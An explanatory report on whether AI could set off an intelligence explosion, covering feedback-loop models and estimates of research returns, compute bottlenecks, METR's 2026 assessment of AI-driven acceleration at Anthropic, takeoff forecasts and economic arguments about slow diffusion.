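|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 years | never finish | 128-fold |
| 1 | 10 years | never finish | 1,024-fold |
| 1.07 | 8.1 years | 21 years | about 1,700-fold |
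| 1.5 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | about 33,000-fold |

Whether r is above 1 matters less than it may seem, because it doesn't determine whether an explosion takes three years or two decades. With r at 1.07, the model eventually reaches infinity, but its first eight years look much like ordinary exponential growth.

The model is also an answer to part of Thorstad's objection, because in it ideas get harder to find at every value of r. When r is 1.5, each doubling of capability requires 1.59 times as much effort as the last. But each doubling also doubles the effort available, so the next one takes less time. When r is 0.7, each doubling requires 2.69 times as much effort, so it takes longer than the last even with twice the effort available.

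In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew roughly 18-fold, or about four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chips did not set off an explosion because people did most of the research, and the number of researchers did not double whenever chips improved.

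### Why the infinity is not real

With r at 1.5, the 51st doubling would take less than a second, but no experiment or training run finishes that quickly. Chalmers notes that relativity, quantum mechanics and finite energy all prevent unlimited growth, although he sees little reason to think human brains are near the limit. Software also has limits, since every useful program needs some calculation. Code that already runs at half the maximum possible speed can be made at most twice as fast.

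In practice, r must eventually fall, so the model is useful only for asking whether r could stay above 1 long enough to matter. Ten doublings with r at 1.5 would change the world even if growth stopped immediately afterwards, but one doubling probably would not.

### What are the estimates of r?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort that produced it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate and lists earlier ones. Of these, Ege Erdil and colleagues made theirs for computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made theirs for language models and computer vision in 2025. The rest come from two 2025 papers for the research group Forethought, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

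| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

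Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the 2024 work by Erdil and colleagues.

The greatest weakness is the estimate of how quickly software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. If research effort triples each year, as the paper assumes, the low figure gives an r of about 0.4 and the high one about 2.1. The periods measured also don't always match. Tadepalli measures the growth in researchers mostly since late 2022, but his main efficiency figure covers April 2024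 to November 2025.

His result is therefore best read as showing how little anyone knows. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but it happened in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest. A good measurement of that growth rate would settle more of the question than everything else in his model combined.

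### When some tasks still need people

In the simple model, a large number of mediocre researchers is equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli considers this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI must therefore get cheaper to run, so that there are more artificial researchers, and become able to do a growing share of research tasks.

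This second requirement addresses Thorstad's bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of the tasks, moving all the human researchers to the remaining 10% allows at least a tenfold speed-up, and if AI does 99%, at least a hundredfold. A bottleneck therefore slows the process without stopping it, as long as the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over the research work that people still do. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of what remains. At that rate, the range of tasks AI can do is growing easily fast enough for an explosion, and the cost of running AI is the likelier obstacle. But this half of his argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that research tasks vary in length as METR's do. Real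 models fail some tasks that take people a minute, and choosing a good research question may be hard to automate however long it takes a person.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each improvement in AI must increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must roughly double effective research effort. That is an increase of about 15% for each point, and one point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

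Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point, so the loop had about 60% of the strength it needed. They based this on a survey of Anthropic's staff that they think probably exaggerates the gain, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

But the conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and the same 9% would be just enough. Because the uncertainty is this large, the calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for telling whether an explosion has begun.

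### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model defines takeoff as the move from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. The model includes much more than software. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained it for general readers, describes two main feedback loops. In one, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. In the other, AI helps design better software and chips.

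Davidson guessed that AI able to do all the work would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better software) as AI able to do a fifth of it. His best guess was about 10,000 times. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year before AI did much of the research, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase would take about four years. Accounting for AI speeding up that research, his central estimate was about three years. He expected superintelligence to follow within one to twelve months.

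Why would progress become so fast near the end? Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just trained its first AGI can immediately run a huge number of copies. One of Davidson's examples goes as follows:

- Today 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, which is 40,000 years of work.
- By the time AGI arrives, the next doubling is 100 times harder and takes 4 million years of work.
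- A tenth of the computers that trained the AGI can run 100 million copies of it.

If 100 million AI copies worked as well as human researchers and divided the work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks. Davidson allowed a month. But the copies couldn't divide the work perfectly, because some steps have to wait for others and many copies would have the same idea.

The full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. Astral Codex Ten found it hard to remove the explosion by changing one major parameter within a realistic range, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a single guess. However, switching all the settings from "best guess" to "conservative" did remove it. Davidson's guess that investors would recognize AI's potential in about 2034 has already proved wrong, since the spending boom was well under way within two years of his report. Sarma and colleagues recommend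 that independent researchers challenge such models as rigorously as they would a climate or economic model, because governments and investors increasingly rely on them.

### Can researchers replace compute?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so many of those 100 million copies might just wait for computers to become free. Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. More careful researchers may need fewer experiments, because they can reject bad ideas in advance and learn more from small tests, but they would still have to train models to find out whether the remaining ideas work.

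Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a company will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. When σ is 0, the company can't change the mix, just as a taxi company can't replace drivers with extra cars. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

Suppose that researchers and compute start out equally important, and the number of researchers then grows 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed:

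| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.67 | 3.8-fold |
| 0 | none |

Davidson's model used a value equivalent to 0.67. With that value, even infinitely many researchers would only quadruple the effort in this example. His model can still produce a rapid takeoff because it also allows the supply of compute to grow.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs whenever r is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r times the researchers' share of the work must exceed 1. If that share is one third, r must be above 3, which is higher than every central estimate in the table of published figures. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require software progress to explode even with a fixed number of human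 researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But the largest models had also grown, so experiments on models close to that size had become more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, σ was about zero, which would rule out an explosion.

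Neither estimate is very reliable. The study had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some wages came from job advertisements. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that is one of the things they wanted to study. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

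In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument. They say better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers could run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, and that an experiment close to the size of those models still uses the same share of a company's computers.

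The reply therefore works if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can predict the result of a large experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. An AI that could make such predictions better than people would loosen the bottleneck further. But some improvements may show their value only in very large models, and researchers, however clever, would still need the compute to test those.

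An experiment could help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### An explosion of which abilities?

Chalmers realised that his argument requires only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and not a single quantity called intelligence. He left open whether other abilities would improve along with it.

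Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check the answers, but much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. AI's uneven progress in 2026 is some evidence for this view.

A narrow acceleration could also stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow until somebody improved the other process. But a system that was good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for AI to learn new tasks from very few examples, and then the gains would spread to tasks it hadn't been trained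 to do.

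## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether AI can set off an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much today's AI helps people build better AI. Until recently, nearly all the figures on this came from AI companies' own reports about themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic opened its internal data to METR, which released its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase.

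### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, along with internal training data, and could ask researchers what the numbers meant. The team also studied training compute, staffing, AI usage and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

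METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's private estimates were also higher than its public statements suggested. In April 2026 it had said that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above two was plausible. Using figures from the private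 version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have imagined a lower one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is a doubling of the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if automation plausibly explains the doubling.

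### How strong is the evidence for a doubling?

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which Mythos Preview had seemed to arrive several months early.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| Range from uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5–2.8 |
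| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The bottom of the range would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

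METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the comparison is misleading. All the estimates are for well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

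A lasting acceleration fits the data better than a jump alone, but a jump could account for part of the apparent doubling. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including more of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of pace, progress after the jump was still about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before.

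### Did AI cause it?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. METR called this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. But two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

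Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottleneck to Anthropic's progress. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". So far, AI has mostly sped up people's research rather than done it for them.

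Another explanation, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread by a pseudonymous writer on AI, is that Anthropic may have been late to train reasoning models on a large scale. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. Anthropic could then have caught up with OpenAI without AI doing much of the research. This would also help explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes all developers.

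A new training method should raise the pace of progress once, and the higher pace should last until the method's gains run out, whereas AI that improves AI should keep raising the pace. dprkay suspects that this second pattern has already begun, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast more recently. But the models' scores are too uncertain to distinguish one increase from two.

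### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Labour speed-up is how many times faster researchers do their work with AI. Overall speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before. Labour speed-up is normally larger. Even if AI writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day, the experiment still has to wait for a computer. Part of the progress also comes from using more training compute, which researchers do not speed up by working faster.

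Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a simple model of the first effect:

software speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experimental compute)^0.45,

where the increase is measured against the previous trend. For the second effect, suppose that better software used to supply two-thirds of progress and larger training runs the other third. Then

overall speed-up = ⅓ + ⅔ × software speed-up.

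To double overall progress without extra compute, software must improve 2.5 times as fast, and researchers must work about 5.3 times as fast.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reached a similar result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimated that software progress had to be two to three times as fast. Because she treated labour and experimental compute as equally important, the labour speed-up had to be the square of this, or about four to nine times.

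She then added a correction because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the new pace. She thought that after several months at that pace, the required labour speed-up might be about tenfold, though it could be much higher or lower. A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading, talking and programming done every day. This is more than a team of ten would get done, since ten people get in one another's way.

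### How much faster do researchers think they work?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. The average in October was about 12. Cotra noted that this agreed well with her estimate of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to be cautious. In early 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then and programmers have had more practice with it, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The error in the programmers' estimates is still relevant, because Anthropic's staff were answering a similar question.

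METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work they produced with it. Someone who uses AI to make a polished chart in an afternoon may have done a week's work, but they might never have thought the chart worth a week. The median reported speed-up was threefold, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2.

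Even these answers may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Most people METR emailed never replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

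METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a larger survey in March, the median answer was a fourfold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical employees worked four times as fast, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

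### What does eight times as much code mean?

Code is easier to count than value. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared programs as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this implied for labour speed-up. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, the simplest model gives

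labour speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The estimated labour speed-up is between 2.7 and 2.9 whether or not coding can easily replace other research work. If it mostly can't, researchers will shift their time to other tasks, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it can do so fairly easily, researchers will spend more time coding, and AI need only have made it about five times as fast.

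The quality of the code matters more. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing, and it helps most with code that people would not otherwise have written. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a labour speed-up of about two. Kwa's preferred estimate was 2.5 from coding alone, not counting any help on other tasks.

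Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought the discount should be larger. If the code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has little value, the real increase is only about 2.5-fold and the labour speed-up about 1.6-fold. But output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that. Wordy code can't explain most of that growth because, by Kwa's account, AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

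An experiment would avoid relying on self-reports or code counts, but METR could not repeat its earlier one because programmers have become so reluctant to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR therefore gave every participant AI and randomly assigned which model each used. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model (giving it extra training) run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, clearly defined task, and most research is less clearly defined. However, the 1.8 figure compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger.

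### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

It is easy to see how a doubling can lead to such a date. Suppose that progress over the past year was twice as fast as before, and that every further stretch of the same amount of progress doubles the pace again. The past stretch took 12 months, so the next takes six, the one after that three, and so on. All the remaining stretches together take 12 months. If the pace rises by a factor of f instead of two each time, the time left is

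12 / (f − 1) months.

| f | Time left |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 1.4 | 2½ years |
| 1.3 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.1 | 10 years |

METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, so even under this simple assumption the date could be anywhere from six months to more than three years away. The assumption itself is much less certain, because METR has measured roughly one increase in pace and nobody knows whether another year's worth of progress would bring an equal increase. As with the earlier feedback model, the stretches also cannot actually shrink to zero.

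Cotra's argument still deserves attention because the acceleration came sooner than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also moved its dates earlier because of METR's result. Karthik Tadepalli, whose estimate of returns to AI research was close to the threshold for an explosion, thought people were changing their minds too quickly.

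### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli's initial explanation of METR's report largely supported it, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he explains why he became less comfortable with that position. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI gave no additional help.

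He also thinks Anthropic must have added experimental compute, because each extra experiment is worth more to the company when its researchers are more productive. In Greenblatt's model, a doubling requires labour to speed up 5.3-fold without extra compute, but only 2.5-fold if experimental compute grows by the same factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that accounting for extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. But he inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it. And if Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the gains from that compute too. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because AI can write more code without waiting for new chip factories but can't run unlimited experiments without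 more chips.

Tadepalli's second objection is to the size of the labour speed-up. He had previously assumed a factor of seven, which produced an overall speed-up of about 1.6 in his version of the model. He then worked out what else this would imply. Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and his figures imply that having four times as many people helps only as much as making everyone twice as fast. With a sevenfold speed-up, a company with 1,000 researchers would therefore get as much done with AI and about 20 of them as with all 1,000 and no AI. With the twelvefold speed-up from the Slack polls, it would need only seven. Even the factor of seven implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its AI, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

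This calculation is a good reason to distrust the polls, but it doesn't prove them wrong. It applies a rule about modest changes in staff to a company that has lost almost everybody, including most of the people who know how its systems work. A sevenfold speed-up might be real for the present staff without making nearly all of them dispensable.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question about smaller losses. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. In Tadepalli's version of Greenblatt's model, these answers imply a labour speed-up of

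0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34 from compute, and 0.6^(−0.5) ≈ 1.29 from headcount.

The close agreement is encouraging, but the speed-up is measured against GPT-5.2, not against having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, their total speed-up would be nearly twofold. GPT-5.2 is the more reasonable baseline for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025, because only help added since then can have raised the pace.

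The table puts the main estimates through the same formulas, with no extra experimental compute and before ideas get harder to find.

| Evidence | Labour speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's estimate from merged code | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| METR's survey of technical workers, by value | 1.4–2 | 1.1–1.3 |
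| OpenAI survey, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Only the Slack polls imply a doubling from AI alone, and they are the weakest evidence in the table. Kwa's figure is from the spring, and models have improved since, so it may now be too low. But more careful measurements of labour speed-up have usually found smaller effects. If METR is right that progress has doubled, the most likely explanation is that AI helped a good deal and that more experiments, more staff or better training methods accounted for much of the rest. METR's redacted evidence might support a larger role for AI, but outsiders can't judge that.

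### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI has published two reports on its own research. In the first, on 6 September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as either.

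*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday at OpenAI. This measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much they contribute, since a person can leave several agents running overnight and throw away most of the results. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's data, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Spending can't keep doubling every five weeks for long.

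OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, according to OpenAI's second report, in November. That rate is consistent with the modest speed-up implied by the company's survey, since someone has to find and fix the failures.

Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 includes results on research automation. Tadepalli thinks these results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Yet DeepMind's newest models have largely caught up with its rivals' on public tests. He argues that if help from internal AI now decided which company was ahead, a company with less of that help should have fallen further behind. His argument is suggestive, but DeepMind may have better internal models than it has released, or it may have made up the difference with compute.

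No outside team has examined OpenAI or DeepMind the way METR examined Anthropic, so nobody knows whether the doubling is typical of the leading companies. Comparing them over the past year is also difficult because OpenAI's progress had already sped up in 2024.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's remaining objection would apply even if METR's estimate were exactly right. One milestone in the AI Futures Project's model is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human researchers. The model treats getting from there to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything as one more stage of AI research. If that is right, faster AI research brings both milestones closer. But many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time dispute this assumption. They think AI will need data from other fields, and much of that data may be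 slow to collect however quickly AI can write and test code.

A drug researcher, for example, may wait years to learn whether a treatment prevents a disease, and testing a new teaching method may take a school year. METR's findings are a reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but we can't infer from them how long an automated AI researcher would need to master work with such slow feedback.

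## Would superhuman AI change the world quickly?

Slow feedback is only one of the delays before a capable AI changes the world. Someone also has to turn the AI into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations may have to rearrange their work, or parliaments change laws, before it makes much difference. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's largest effects will therefore take decades.

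"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and argues that AI will spread as they did, as a tool that people and organisations control. It still compares AI's likely importance to that of the Industrial Revolution.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, such as large language models, from developing applications and from people adopting those applications. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, can only happen so fast, even when a much better model is available. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise its wards the day after a company releases one.

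*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes between individuals learning to use a product and the organisational or legal changes needed to benefit from it fully. People's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional change is harder to forecast because many people may have to agree to it. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the delay in replacing it is obviously expensive.

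Electricity is their main historical comparison. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories took about 40 years to gain much productivity from them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft, and every machine had to stand where the shaft could drive it. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, new skills and new ways of managing people.

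Adoption is also slower in work where mistakes are dangerous. *Why the Biggest Revolution May Be Surprisingly Ordinary* (Batabyal, 2026), an economist's summary of the essay, repeats its example of a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in early tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. It is sensible for hospitals to wait for better evidence before trusting such a tool, but the same caution will slow the adoption of tools that work.

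Therefore, no new model, however impressive, can refute the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor said so when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and they told readers not to treat the disappointment as support for their view. They call their thesis "almost tautological". Testing it requires measuring how quickly people put AI to productive use.

### How one slow step limits the rest

Suppose a process takes ten hours, five of which AI can do. If AI's half becomes instantaneous and the other half stays the same, the process takes five hours, so output at most doubles. More generally, if AI can do a share a of the work and makes that share s times as fast, then

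speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Steady improvement in AI can then produce less and less growth. In this table, AI does its half twice as fast every year:

| Year | AI's half | People's half | Output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 h | 5 h | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2.5 h | 5 h | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.25 h | 5 h | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.63 h | 5 h | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.31 h | 5 h | 1.88 | 6% |

An AI developer would see a smooth exponential trend, while an economist would see a burst of growth that was already fading.

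Software may be a real example. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would go only about 1.5 times as fast.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which also determines whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI research. Here it measures how easily machines can replace workers across the whole economy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that if the elasticity is below 1, adding machines can't sustain growth unless workers also become more productive. If it is above 1, building more machines can be enough to sustain growth.

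### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, searched economic data for signs that growth was about to explode. He defined an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. He thought that whether growth would reach that point depended on how easily information could replace conventional inputs such as labour.

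Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital slowly receives a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Once machines produce nearly everything, most of what they produce can go into building more machines. Leaving out wear and tear, the stock of capital K then follows

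dK/dt = c · e^(0.1t) · K,

where c depends on how much the economy invests. This has the same form as Kurzweil's equation for computing, and its solution is likewise one exponential on top of another.

If the American economy were approaching such a point, certain changes should show up in advance. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* goes through the tests and Nordhaus's original results:

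| Sign of an approaching singularity | Was it happening? |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on information goods | No |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Investment goods are getting cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate | No |
| The stock of capital is rising rapidly relative to output | No |
| Capital is receiving a larger share of national income | Yes, modestly |
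| Information technology is becoming a larger share of capital | Yes |

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, he concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. At that rate, the economy would double in about four years, the doubling time Christiano uses in his test for a slow takeoff.

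Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers were not already transforming the economy, but much weaker evidence about future AI. His data came from before modern language models, when computers could replace people in relatively few tasks. An AI that could do most intellectual work would raise the elasticity, and we can't tell from earlier data by how much. The tests could also miss a sudden change, because they rely on trends that build up over years.

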